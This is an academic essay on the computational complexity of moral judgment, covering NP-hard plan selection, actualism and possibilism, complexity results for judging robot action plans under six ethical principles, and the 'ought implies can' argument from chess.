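A better argument that yes-or-no questions are hard starts from the difficulty of open-ended ones. Suppose an agent has thirty possible actions and knows that the best plan is worth a whole number of points between 0 and 1,000. A helper can instantly answer any question of the form "Is there a plan worth at least *k*?" The agent asks about 500, then about 750 or 250 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range. Ten halvings can separate 1,024 possibilities, so ten answers are enough to find the exact value.

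The agent then goes through the thirty actions one at a time. For each, it asks whether some plan reaches that value, includes the action, and matches the choices it has already made. If so, it includes the action, and if not, it leaves the action out. After these thirty questions, it has a complete plan that is the best or tied for best.

The town council in the flood example could do this with eight questions. If it knows the best plan is worth between 0 and 15 points, it first asks whether any plan is worth at least 8 (yes), 12 (yes), 14 (yes) and 15 (no), so the best plan is worth 14. It then asks whether a plan worth 14 can include the shelter (yes), the shelter and the medicine (yes), and those two with the blankets (no). Finally, it asks whether a plan worth 14 can include the shelter, the medicine and the radio notice without the blankets (yes).

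Each later question is a smaller problem of the same kind as the earlier ones, at least if a plan's value comes from values for single actions and bonuses or penalties for pairs. To leave an action out, the agent deletes it from the list. To include it, the agent counts its points towards the target and adds its bonus or penalty with each remaining action to that action's value.

If a fast method could answer "Is there a plan worth at least *k*?", the agent could find the best plan by running it forty times instead of searching through a billion plans. But finding the best plan is NP-hard when actions can interfere with each other, so no fast method can answer the yes-or-no question unless P = NP. The argument also holds for large values, because finding the highest value takes only thirty questions when values range from 0 to a billion, compared with ten when they range from 0 to 1,000.

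Some yes-or-no questions are much less useful. If the helper would answer only "Is this plan the best?", each "no" would rule out one plan, and an unlucky agent with no other information might have to ask about a billion times. A question is more useful if it covers many plans at once. "Is there a best plan that includes this act?" does so even though it mentions only one act, because the answer depends on everything the agent could do along with it. Judging a single act can therefore be as hard as searching through all the plans, if the right moral theory makes the answer depend on them.

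### Checking an act against earlier commitments

Passamonti's formula also requires the answer to be consistent with prior commitments, which is another possible source of combinatorial explosion. Suppose someone has promised an evening this weekend to each of three friends, but has only Saturday and Sunday evenings free. They can keep any two of the promises, but not all three. An agent who compares a new commitment with each old one separately can therefore miss a conflict that appears only when all of them are considered together.

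Exhaustive search would show whether any way of acting satisfies all the commitments, but a hundred separate yes-or-no decisions give 2^100 combinations, which is too many to check.

Whether there is a faster way depends on how many alternatives each commitment allows. If each allows at most two, such as "I'll do the shopping or the cooking", the problem is tractable. Ruling out one alternative forces the other, which may rule out something else, and the agent can follow these chains to see whether they end in a contradiction. If each commitment may allow three alternatives, the problem becomes 3-SAT. Stenseke gives the general form, satisfiability, as a standard example of an NP-complete problem.

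People often avoid the full check by keeping a diary. The diary already contains one way of meeting all their commitments, so they can accept a new request at once if it fits into a gap. If it doesn't fit, it may still be compatible with what they have promised, because moving a few appointments might make room. Ruling that out can require a search through every possible rearrangement.

Commitments can also be general rules, such as "Everyone who has harmed someone must help someone else." In his 1936 paper, Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every set of statements in standard logic, whether they contradict one another. This gives Passamonti a more promising way to connect Turing's work to moral questions than the drone does, because the difficulty lies in the question itself and not in whether a machine will stop.

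The difficulty disappears if the rules apply to a fixed group of people, since there are then only finitely many situations to check. The group's size must have a limit, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can tell, for every set of rules, whether some finite world satisfies them all. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses this theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify the safety of AI systems across all finite sizes of hardware. A person checking promises to a dozen colleagues is dealing with a fixed group, so the search is at worst very long.

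### Professor Procrastinate

How hard it is to judge one act can also depend on how the judgment should account for what the agent will do later. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, usually using a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces to Holly Smith. In a well-known version by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and nothing would prevent him from doing so. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and the book would never get a review, which is the worst outcome.

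Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts he could perform over the rest of his life. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because things would actually go better if he declined than if he accepted. The two sides can agree on these values and on what he is able to do, but still disagree about whether his likely failure to write should affect what he ought to do now.

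To answer "Should he accept?", a possibilist has to compare the best future in which the professor accepts with the best future in which he declines. This can require considering choices throughout the rest of his life, though the story has only three plans to compare. If accepting affected twenty later yes-or-no choices, there would be more than a million ways to continue after accepting, and the best might be hard to find if those choices interfered with one another.

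An actualist needs only two forecasts, one for accepting and one for declining, because the professor's later choices matter only as part of what would happen. A hundred possible replies would require a hundred forecasts. This approach is sometimes much easier. If the professor has written two of the last twenty reviews he agreed to write, a colleague can make a fair guess in a few seconds about whether he will write this one.

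An exact forecast may be much harder. Suppose the professor is a careful planner and will write the review only if it belongs in the best possible schedule for next month. To know whether he would write it, he has to find that schedule now, so the search comes back as part of the forecast. If he were a machine that began writing only when some other program had finished, no algorithm could forecast correctly for every such machine whether it would ever start. (A deadline would make the question decidable, because a forecaster could run the program until the deadline and see.)

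There may be no fact about what the professor would do. The debate usually assumes there is one, but *Probabilism* develops an alternative for people whose future choices are still open. If all anyone can know is the chance that he will write the review, one natural approach is to multiply that chance by 10 and compare the result with 5. He should then accept if he is more likely than not to write it. A rough estimate of the chance is enough, as long as it is right about whether the chance is above one half.

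Actualism takes less calculation, but that is not a reason to think it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, but actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone today. Critics object that this lets people escape their obligations by being disposed to behave badly. Possibilists face the opposite objection, because they have to say that Procrastinate ought to accept, however terrible the result would be when he failed to write. Many reply that he also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he isn't going to write.

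That reply makes the forecast necessary again, because nobody can tell whether the condition holds without predicting what he will do. A friend advising the professor needs the prediction too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the possibilist Fred Feldman, who imagines a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. Hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, so he ought to turn right, but nobody should tell him to. A possibilist adviser may therefore have to search for the best life to find out what the professor ought to do, and also forecast his behaviour to know what to tell him.

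### When correct answers don't add up to a good plan

Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they thought that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and then write, though he can't do both. Their defence, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline because he wouldn't write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that would be false, and he would have had no obligation to decline.

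They also separated evaluating each option from choosing which set of options to compare, as *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) explains. For "Should he accept?", the set contains accepting and declining, and declining is better. For "Should he accept and write?", the set contains whole courses of action, and accepting and writing is best. On this view, the wording of a yes-or-no question can determine its answer.

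This matters for the method of finding a plan by asking about one action after another. An agent that used it with Jackson and Pargetter's answers would conclude that the professor should not accept, and would end up with a plan worth 5 when one worth 10 was available. The result is worse in another of Smith's cases. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck, and is about to change lanes without speeding up, which will disrupt the traffic. It would be better for her to stay in her lane, given that she isn't going to speed up, and better to speed up, given that she is going to change lanes. If she does both, she hits the truck, which is the worst of the four possible outcomes.

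Smith concluded that the agent should judge complete combinations of simultaneous acts, rather than judge each act while treating the others as settled. This idea developed into maximalism, which Portmore defends. Maximalists directly evaluate only fully specified options. They consider a less specific act permissible if a permissible, fully specified option includes it. The opposing view, omnism, is that the same test applies directly to every option, however loosely described.

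Portmore imagines a doctor who can give a patient the proper dose of a drug, an improper dose or nothing. The proper dose would be best, and an improper dose would kill him. She hates his race and is forming the intention to kill him, so if she injected him at all, she would use an improper dose. If an act is permissible only when it has the best consequences, omnism implies that she may inject the proper dose but may not inject the drug. Portmore finds this absurd, because she can't do the former without doing the latter. Maximalists can say that injecting the drug is permissible because injecting the proper dose is, and that injecting an improper dose remains forbidden.

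Under maximalism, the flood council can build a best plan from yes-or-no answers, as long as each question includes the choices already made. It could ask whether it may open the shelter, then whether it may open the shelter and send the medicine, and so on. If it asked about each action separately, it might choose actions from two equally good plans that combine badly. But because the answers can be used to build a best plan, they can be as hard to find as the plan itself. Broadcasting the notice, for example, would do harm if the council did nothing else, and is permissible only because the best plan includes it. A council that doesn't know the best plan may have no quick way to tell whether broadcasting is permissible.

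How long the search takes depends on which plans count as options. Portmore later summed up his general position in the slogan that a person ought always to do the best of some subset of their options (from his book *Opting for the Best*, quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece of the same name). In the 2016 paper he applies a limit of this kind to Procrastinate. If the professor could ensure that he writes the review by firmly resolving now to do so, he ought to accept and make that resolution. If he would put the review off whatever he resolved, accepting and writing isn't among his present options, and he ought to decline.

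Portmore's answer therefore requires both forecasts and a search. For each plan the professor could resolve on now, he has to predict whether he would keep the resolution, then choose the best of the plans he would carry out. If he could make any of a million detailed resolutions, this could take longer than either the possibilist's search or the actualist's two forecasts. But a person deciding how to answer an invitation tonight may have only a few serious resolutions to consider, such as to decline, to accept and start on the day the book arrives, or to accept and ask a colleague to check on progress every Friday.

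## Judging a whole plan by different moral principles

How long it takes to judge a plan also depends on the moral principle applied. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), the University of Freiburg computer scientists Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel compare how much work it takes to decide whether a plan is permissible under six principles. They assume that a machine, such as a household robot, has already produced the plan. Some principles only require reading the plan through once, while others may require searching through shortened versions of it or through everything the agent could have brought about instead.

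### Facts, actions and values

In their model, the world is a list of facts, such as "the lever points right". An action has preconditions, facts that must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, facts it makes true. Some effects depend on circumstances. For example, pulling a lever moves it left if it points right and right if it points left. Other events happen at set times whatever the agent does. The agent's goal is a set of facts that should hold at the end.

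The modeller also gives every action and every fact a number, negative for bad, positive for good and zero for neutral. The value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the facts that hold at the end. An action's value doesn't have to match the values of its effects. Some moral theories hold that lying is bad in itself, so the modeller can give lying a negative value even where a lie would do only good.

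The main example is the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the model, pulling the lever has a value of 0. The survival of the five is worth 5 and their death −5, while the survival of the one is worth 1 and his death −1. The goal is for the five to live. The outcome is worth 5 − 1 = 4 if the bystander pulls the lever and 1 − 5 = −4 otherwise.

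In a second version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a footbridge onto the track, which kills him. The outcomes are again worth 4 and −4, but pushing has a value of −1 in itself.

### Six verdicts on pulling the lever

Under the paper's version of deontology, a plan is permissible if none of its actions has a negative value. It permits pulling the lever but not pushing the man. Judging a plan this way requires checking each action once, without considering effects or alternatives.

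Utilitarianism permits a plan only if its outcome is at least as good as every other outcome the agent could have reached. Pulling the lever is permissible because 4 is more than −4, and so is pushing the man. Doing nothing is impermissible in both cases.

The do-no-harm principle forbids a plan if some bad fact holds at the end that the agent could have prevented by leaving out some of its own actions. The man on the side track would have lived if the bystander hadn't pulled the lever, so the principle forbids pulling it. It always permits doing nothing, even when five people die, because an agent that does nothing has no actions to leave out.

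A stricter principle is named after Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which also forbids robots from allowing harm through inaction. A plan passes only if no other plan could have prevented any of the harms that remain. The bystander can't satisfy this principle, because pulling the lever leads to a death that doing nothing would have prevented, and doing nothing leads to five that pulling it would have prevented. The judge considers each harm separately, so it makes no difference that the bystander can't prevent them all.

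Another principle allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the agent's goal. To tell these apart, the judge imagines that the plan goes ahead without the harm and checks whether the agent still reaches the goal. If the trolley took the side track but left the man there unhurt, the five would still live, so his death is a side effect and pulling the lever is permissible. If the push had no effect on the big man, he would still be on the bridge and the trolley would hit the five, so his death counts as a means.

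That last verdict depends on how the modellers divided up the facts. They treat "dead on the track" as a single fact. If "on the track" and "dead" were separate facts, the judge could remove the death and leave the man in the trolley's way. The five would then survive, and the same death would count as a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and more computing power cannot solve it.

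The principle of double effect combines several of these tests. No action may be bad in itself, the goal must include something good and nothing bad, no harm may be a means to the goal, and the outcome must have positive value overall. Pulling the lever meets every condition, but pushing the man violates two, because pushing is bad in itself and his death is a means to the goal.

| Principle | What the judge compares the plan with | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | Difficulty of judging |
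|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Nothing else | Yes | No | Linear time |
| Do no harm | The plan with any of its actions left out | No | No | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | The plan with the harm removed from any of its actions | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The plan with the harm removed from any of its actions | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's law | Every outcome the agent could reach | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
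| Utilitarianism | Every outcome the agent could reach | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |

Linear time means that the time needed to judge a plan grows in proportion to the number of actions in it. A 2020 journal version of the paper also covers a deontology of goals, and Stenseke reports that judging a plan by this principle takes linear time too.

### Why harm is hard to trace to a plan

The do-no-harm test is easy when there is only one action to leave out. Longer plans are harder because actions can cause harm jointly. For example, if a gardening robot tips two chemicals into a pond and either alone would kill the fish, leaving out one of them wouldn't save the fish. A judge who left out one action at a time would therefore conclude that the robot had done no harm.

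Comparing the plan with doing nothing would catch the gardening robot, but it fails in other cases. A nursing robot might give a patient a painkiller and then a second drug that cancels it. The patient ends up in pain, but would also have been in pain if the robot had done nothing. The harm shows up only when the judge leaves out the second drug and keeps the first. Lindner and colleagues therefore have the judge consider every way of leaving out actions, which for a plan with thirty actions means more than a billion shortened versions.

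The judge needs to find only one shortened version without the harm to condemn the plan, but must rule out every such version to approve it. Computer scientists place such problems in a class called co-NP, the yes-or-no problems for which the right evidence lets a person confirm a "no" in polynomial time. In NP, the evidence confirms a "yes" instead. Here, "no" means that the plan is impermissible, and an accuser can prove it by naming a harm and the actions the agent should have left out. The judge then goes through the shortened plan once to see whether the harm is gone.

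A co-NP-complete problem is in co-NP and is at least as hard as every other problem there. A fast method for solving one would imply that P = NP, so probably no such method exists. Most computer scientists also believe that NP and co-NP are different classes. If they are right, some permissible plans have no short proof that they are permissible, even though every impermissible plan has a short proof that it is impermissible.

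To prove that the do-no-harm test is this hard, Lindner and colleagues hide a 3-SAT problem inside a plan. In a medical version, a patient starts out in pain and the agent turns on thirty switches. A machine then relieves the pain if the switches meet a long list of conditions, each of the form "this switch is on, or that one is off, or that other one is on". The agent's last action brings the pain back. Leaving out the last action helps only if the machine relieved the pain in the first place, and for that the agent may also have had to leave some of the switches off. So to decide whether the plan is to blame for the pain, the judge has to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. (The printed proof has two slips. The action that should remove the harm causes it instead, and the last line says "impermissibility" where it should say "permissibility". The result holds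 once both are corrected.)

Easier versions of the do-no-harm principle exist, but they lead to different verdicts. Lindner and colleagues mention a 1994 version by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that accepts any harm at the end of a plan if the same harm was there at the start, so a judge only has to compare the start with the end. But the nursing robot passes this test, because its patient was in pain all along. The test would also need an addition to handle the trolley case, since the five are alive at the start and die if the bystander does nothing. The explosion in the harder version comes from the moral decision to hold an agent responsible for undoing its own good work.

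### When a harm is a means

The rule against using harm as a means is difficult for a similar reason, although the judge removes effects instead of whole actions. An earlier proposal by Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord avoided the search by looking at the order of events. Roughly, it counted a fact as a means to a later one if the agent needed the first fact for an action that came before the later one. In a 2018 workshop version of the paper, Lindner and colleagues test this on a robot that announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob before Alice. The robot can serve Bob only because he wants tea, and it serves him first, so the proposal would count his wish as a means to Alice getting her tea. If the judge instead removes Bob's wish, Alice still gets her tea, so his wish was not a means.

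Reasoning in this way brings back the problem of combinations, because the judge has to be ready to try every combination of removals. Someone who turns on a lamp and lights a candle to find an object uses light as a means, but the object stays visible if only one of the two fails to give light. The judge has to remove the light from both. Removing an effect everywhere doesn't always work either. If an agent presses a light switch twice, the light ends up as it began. Removing both presses leaves that result the same, but removing only one changes it.

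A plan can pass the do-no-harm test and still fail this one. Suppose a single action rings a bell and breaks a vase that was about to fall and break anyway. A door opens if the bell has rung and the vase has broken, or if neither has happened. The action did no avoidable harm, because the vase would have broken without it. But the breakage was a means to opening the door, because the door would have stayed shut if the bell had rung and the vase had not broken.

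Under double effect, the judge can check everything else quickly, so its difficulty comes entirely from the condition about means.

### Why judging by outcomes is harder still

Under utilitarianism, an accuser has to show that the agent could have reached a better outcome. Stating the better outcome is easy, but showing how to reach it may take far too long. Suppose a safe containing medicine has a row of thirty switches, all off, and opens when all are on. A switch turns on only if every switch to its right is already on, and turning it on turns all of those off. Opening the safe would take seven moves with three switches, but 1,073,741,823 with thirty.

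On the paper's definition, leaving the patient untreated would be wrong if those billion moves led to a better outcome, because the definition sets no limit on how long the alternative may take. This is why the problem is in PSPACE but not known to be in co-NP. The judge needs little memory, as with the car stuck in the crowded car park, but may have no short piece of evidence to check.

Lindner and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. Their proof attaches a small moral choice to an arbitrary planning puzzle. For example, a host can feed one guest by pressing a button, but can feed a second only if the car at the back of the car park gets out. Feeding one guest is worth 1 and feeding both is worth 2. Stopping after the first guest is permissible only if the car can't get out, so anyone judging that plan has to solve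 the parking puzzle.

The plan in this example has one action. In the corresponding proof for Asimov's law, the agent does nothing, and the judge has to work out whether the agent could have prevented a harm. Short plans are easy to judge under the do-no-harm principle because they have few shortened versions, however many alternatives the agent had. Under utilitarianism, they can be as hard to judge as any other plan, because the judge has to search through those alternatives.

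A deadline could put utilitarian judgment in co-NP, the same class as the do-no-harm test. Suppose the problem included a timetable with one slot for each action the agent had time for. Someone objecting to the agent's plan could fill in a better one, and the judge could check it slot by slot. Utilitarianism therefore ranks as harder partly because its judge may consider alternatives of any length, including plans too long for any real agent to carry out.

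All these results are about judging a given plan. Deontology loses most of its advantage when the agent has to find a plan itself. The agent can rule out the forbidden actions in linear time, but it must then reach its goal with the actions that are left. This is an ordinary planning problem, which in this model is PSPACE-complete even if no action is forbidden. Doing nothing would break no rule about what the agent may do, but it would rarely achieve the goal. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, Benninger (2018) evaluates several ways of generating plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle.

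### An earlier ranking that put duties and outcomes together

Fourteen years before the Freiburg paper, Carson Reynolds's *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (2005) ranked moral theories differently. Reynolds defined a "satisfaction condition" for each of three theories and analysed how long it would take to meet it. Consequentialism and deontology fell into equivalent complexity classes, with hedonism below them. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), Reynolds found that both of the harder theories need exponential time in the worst case. They say this conflicts with the Freiburg results.

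The two analyses hardly conflict over consequentialism, since utilitarian judgment is PSPACE-complete in the Freiburg model, and every known method for PSPACE-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. They conflict over deontology, where Reynolds's analysis gives exponential time and the Freiburg model gives linear time, probably because the tasks are different. In the Freiburg model, someone has already marked each action as good, bad or neutral, and the judge reads the marks. Reynolds set out to analyse how an action is evaluated, and the time this takes depends on what a duty requires the agent to find out.

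The Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", shows how much this can vary. Stenseke considers an agent with two possible actions and five preferences. If the agent checks each action only against its own preferences, it makes ten checks. If it considers the preferences of everyone in a world of eight billion people, it makes 80 billion. Both counts grow polynomially, but the second version makes the agent consider everybody affected, much as a consequentialist would. Hedonism's lower place would also make sense if a hedonist considers only their own pleasure.

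The Freiburg version of deontology, in which each act has a fixed moral verdict, takes less computation to apply than consequentialism, but this result does not cover the two theories in general.

### An experiment with stored rules

Stenseke and Balkenius also measured how much computation three simple algorithms used, counting every program step as one unit. They simulated ten situations, each with its own set of possible actions, and gave every action a random whole-number value between −40 and +40. The algorithms started without these values and could get an action's value only by performing it. Each algorithm made 300 decisions.

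The first algorithm tried every action in a situation, then compared all the recorded values each time the situation came up and took the best action. The second took the first action it had recorded as having a positive value, and tried something new only if there was none. The third worked like the first until it had found the best action, then stored a rule of the form "in this situation, do that" and followed it from then on.

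All three algorithms settled after about 100 decisions. The second was much faster than the first but chose actions that were only good enough. The third reached the same values as the first with a twentieth of the computation.

The saving depends on how the simulation was set up. With ten situations in 300 decisions, each came up about thirty times, so a stored rule had many chances to save more work than it took to create. If no situation came up twice, storing rules would save nothing. Each decision also involved only one action, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when actions combine.

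The step count also leaves out the harm done while learning. To find the best action, the first and third algorithms had to perform every action once, and if all values were equally likely, about half of those actions did harm. The second algorithm needed only about two tries on average to find an action with a positive value. It would have averaged only about 20 points per decision, but it would have done much less harm while learning. Stenseke and Balkenius acknowledge that trying everything is reasonable only where no action would be devastating.

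### What it takes to follow a rule

The view that rules take little effort to apply once people have them has some support from psychology. Stenseke cites a 2008 experiment by Joshua Greene and colleagues in which people judged moral dilemmas while doing a second task. The extra task slowed their utilitarian judgments but not their other ones.

Stenseke argues that a machine can follow a rule such as "if X, do Y" with little computation only if Y is always the right response to X and the machine can recognise X. If someone has stored the right action for every possible input, the machine can respond in a fixed number of steps, however many inputs there are. But this saves computation by using more memory. If situations differed in just thirty yes-or-no features, a complete list would need more than a billion entries, and somebody would have to fill them in correctly.

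Recognising that a rule applies can be the hardest part of following it. "Do not harm others" is fairly easy for a self-driving car to interpret, since most of the harm it could do comes from collisions. A robot in a classroom could harm children in countless ways, many of which wouldn't look like harm until later. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* makes a similar point with a simple robot in a simple setting. To obey even a few ethical rules, the robot needs to work out which facts matter to its decision and what the people it works with believe and intend.

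Institutions help people with this. Stenseke points out that legislators write laws for people to understand, and that lawyers and judges work out how a law applies when it isn't clear. A driver who stops at a red light benefits from others having already decided where to put the light and what it should mean.

Somebody also has to justify the rule. In the Freiburg model, pushing the man is impermissible under deontology because the modellers gave it a value of −1. Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to push one person to save five, but the deontological judge receives the answer as part of its input. For a plan with one action, that answer is the verdict. A utilitarian judge also receives moral judgments, in the values assigned to facts, but it still has to search for the best outcome.

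If a rule must be justified by its results, finding it may be as hard as any of the problems it was meant to avoid. One way to choose rules is to look for a pattern of behaviour that gives the greatest total benefit and that nobody could gain by abandoning alone. Stenseke notes that finding one is NP-hard. A religious believer or a loyal official can instead accept a rule on authority, but then depends on the authority being right.

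Even a justified rule can still require a search through possible plans if it has exceptions. Many people think it is wrong to break into a stranger's cabin unless there is no other way to survive the night. A hiker who can see only a cabin, a cave and a road can apply this rule by considering each in turn. In general, though, "there is no other way" is a claim about every plan the agent could carry out. Checking that claim is PSPACE-complete in the Freiburg model, just like judging by outcomes.

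## Beating a chess champion: whether a best act that no one can find is a duty

It is unclear whether someone can have a duty to take their best option if they can't work out which option that is. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do, so someone who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) defends a version that requires both the ability and the opportunity, so a strong swimmer who is a hundred miles inland has no such duty either.

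Under the principle, people have no duty to perform physical feats that are beyond them, but the best plan may not require any such feats. An agent might be able to carry out every step easily but not know which steps to take.

### The argument from chess

In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) argues that someone in this position is unable to do what is best. The paper argues against objective consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences, whether or not they know what that is.

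Suppose something important depends on a novice beating Anatoly Karpov, a former world chess champion. She knows the rules and can move every piece. If she has about thirty possible moves each turn and the game lasts forty turns, she can play any of about 10⁵⁹ series of moves, and at least one of them would beat Karpov. Even so, most people would say that she can't beat him. Howard-Snyder thinks that people are in the same position when they try to bring about the best outcome, because the right series of choices in life is even harder to find than the right series of chess moves. The argument can be set out as follows:

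1. If objective consequentialism is true, people always ought to produce the best consequences available.
2. At least sometimes, people can't produce the best consequences available.
3. People ought to do something only if they can do it.
4. Therefore, objective consequentialism is false.

Howard-Snyder is concerned that people know too little about the future, but the argument also covers agents who know everything relevant and can't do the calculation. An agent with thirty possible actions might have a complete list of their values and interactions. If the list is too hard to search, the agent is as unlikely to hit on the best plan as the novice is to hit on the winning moves.

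The conclusion would then hold only for cases that are too hard. A council with four possible actions can compare all fifteen plans in a few minutes, so the argument gives no reason to deny that it has a duty to choose the best one. Whether a case is too hard also depends on the agent's equipment. A novice with a chess program on her phone could beat any human champion if the rules allowed it. An agent could therefore gain or lose a duty to do what is best by gaining or losing the use of a computer.

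### Whether the novice is able to win

Howard-Snyder ties ability to responsibility. It makes sense to hold someone responsible for doing something only if it was up to them, and it was up to them only if choosing to do it would have made it very likely that they did it. Success need not be certain, since the tennis champion Pete Sampras could serve an ace against most players even though he sometimes failed when he tried. The novice is different because deciding to win barely helps her choose her moves.

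If she won by luck, someone might say that she must have been able to win. The philosopher J. L. Austin said the same of a golfer who sinks a difficult putt. Howard-Snyder disagrees, citing Mark Brown's work on the logic of ability, which denies that doing something implies being able to do it. Brown also denies that "she can do A or B" implies "she can do A, or she can do B". For example, someone drawing from a face-down pack of cards can draw a card that is either red or black, but can't draw a red one at will or a black one at will. Similarly, the novice can choose from a set of moves that includes the winning ones without being able to win. *"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"* (2016) argues similarly that people in history may have achieved something by a fluke even though it was never feasible.

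Erik Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, doubts that people are unable to produce the best consequences. Suppose someone has one chance to open a safe and doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. They can dial any ten digits, so they can dial these, which would open the safe. Carlson suggests that a person may be able to do something if they would do it by performing some other act, and would succeed in performing that act if they tried. In this sense the person can open the safe, and the novice can beat Karpov.

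Andrić (2016) replies that this gives people too many abilities, and borrows an example from Eric Wiland. Anyone who can type could press the right keys, in the right order, to produce an article that explains how to cure AIDS. There are about 10²⁸⁶³ possible texts of 2,000 letters and spaces, and a typist could produce any of them. If people were able to write the article in the sense that matters morally, ordinary morality would require them to write it, because it would save so many lives. Ordinary morality doesn't require this, so they are not able to write it in that sense.

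Consequentialists who keep Carlson's sense of "can" also have to accept that people almost never act rightly. Wiland (2005), in *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism*, argues that whatever a person does, they could almost certainly have done something else with better consequences. Wiland sees this as a reason to reject objective consequentialism. A defender could reply that "wrong" only means "not the best", and that most chess moves fall short of the best without being blunders. But "wrong" would then have little to do with guilt or blame, and consequentialists would need another way to distinguish a murder from a slightly inefficient donation.

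The philosopher Andrew Cortens pointed out that Howard-Snyder's stricter sense of "can" also has a problem. Sometimes people don't know what they ought to do because they don't know which moral theory is true. If this ignorance made them unable to do what they ought to do, then by the principle that "ought" implies "can", it would be false that they ought to do what they ought to do, which is absurd.

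Howard-Snyder answers that such cases are rare, and that ignorance is no excuse when it results from people's own callousness or self-deception, as it often does. She adds that an earnest attempt to do the right thing nearly always makes success more likely, and that ability requires only that trying would significantly raise the chance of success. This is a lower standard than the one that ruled out the novice, who also has a better chance of beating Karpov if she tries than if she moves pieces at random. The argument needs a standard that people usually meet when they try to do what is right, but not when they try to do what is best, and Howard-Snyder doesn't specify in the notes how large an increase in the chance of success would separate the two.

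### What the person has a duty to do

Carlson also has a reply that works even if nobody can produce the best consequences in Howard-Snyder's sense. The person at the safe ought to dial 448-961-5237, which they can do. Dialling it has the property of producing the best consequences, but it doesn't follow that the person has a duty to perform an act of the type "producing the best consequences", which they may be unable to do on purpose.

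Howard-Snyder objects that objective consequentialism would then be an enormous list of unrelated duties. The novice would have a duty to move a particular pawn, someone else to check their email, and a third person to take two steps to the left. Andrić answers that the duties are related because they share an explanation. Objective consequentialism says that an act is obligatory if and only if its consequences are better than those of any alternative. Andrić takes this to state what makes acts obligatory, and holds that nobody has a further duty to follow it as an instruction. The novice's only duty is therefore to play the winning moves, which she can do.

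Oddly, this means the novice can do what she ought to do, but not under the description "what I ought to do". Andrić accepts this and points out that other moral theories need the same distinction. Suppose someone opens a door and injures a person they had no way of knowing was behind it. A defender of rights can say that they had a duty not to open the door, which they could easily have left shut. The defender doesn't have to add that they had a duty under the description "avoid injuring the person".

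In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment* (1999), Qizilbash agrees that Howard-Snyder doesn't take seriously enough the version of the theory that covers only acts people can perform. But Qizilbash thinks other arguments from "ought" implies "can" discredit that version too. Howard-Snyder's *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999) defends the original argument against both critics.

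Andrić's reply seems to defeat the argument from chess as it stands, because the agent can perform every act that the theory picks out. The same is true when the obstacle is a calculation, since an agent who was handed the best of a billion plans could carry it out step by step. The principle that "ought" implies "can" therefore doesn't rule out intractable duties. People who still find such duties objectionable may really object that the theory can't help anyone find out what to do.

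### A standard of rightness without a method

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argues that practical difficulties of this kind don't count against a moral theory. Act utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. Critics had argued that it must be false because applying it leads to practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales replies that they confused an account of what makes acts right, which philosophers now usually call a criterion of rightness, with a procedure for making decisions.

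A definition can be correct without helping anyone find the thing it defines. Defining the winning lottery ticket as the one whose number comes up in the draw is complete and correct, but it doesn't help anyone choose which ticket to buy. Computer science has many similar cases. "The shortest round trip through these thousand towns" has a clear meaning even if nobody can find the trip, and a traveller who takes a longer route still hasn't taken the shortest one.

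G. E. Moore had accepted a similar gap between duty and knowledge in the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He defined a duty as the act that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative. To show that an act was a duty, a person would have to know all the effects of that act and of every alternative, throughout an infinite future, and how good those effects were. Moore concluded that nobody can ever show this. He thought practical ethics could at most hope to find out which of a few alternatives likely to occur to people would generally have the best results.

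Moore says a person would need to know the alternatives as well as their effects. Carlson notes that Howard-Snyder doesn't discuss the problem of identifying the alternatives. Combinatorial explosion makes identifying them harder, even for an agent with a fairly short list of actions.

Utilitarians can add a separate decision procedure to their criterion of right action. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls such views indirect utilitarianism and associates them with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. On such a view, a doctor might decide by following hospital guidelines, but the decision would still be wrong if another treatment would have done more good.

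### Whether a moral theory has to be usable

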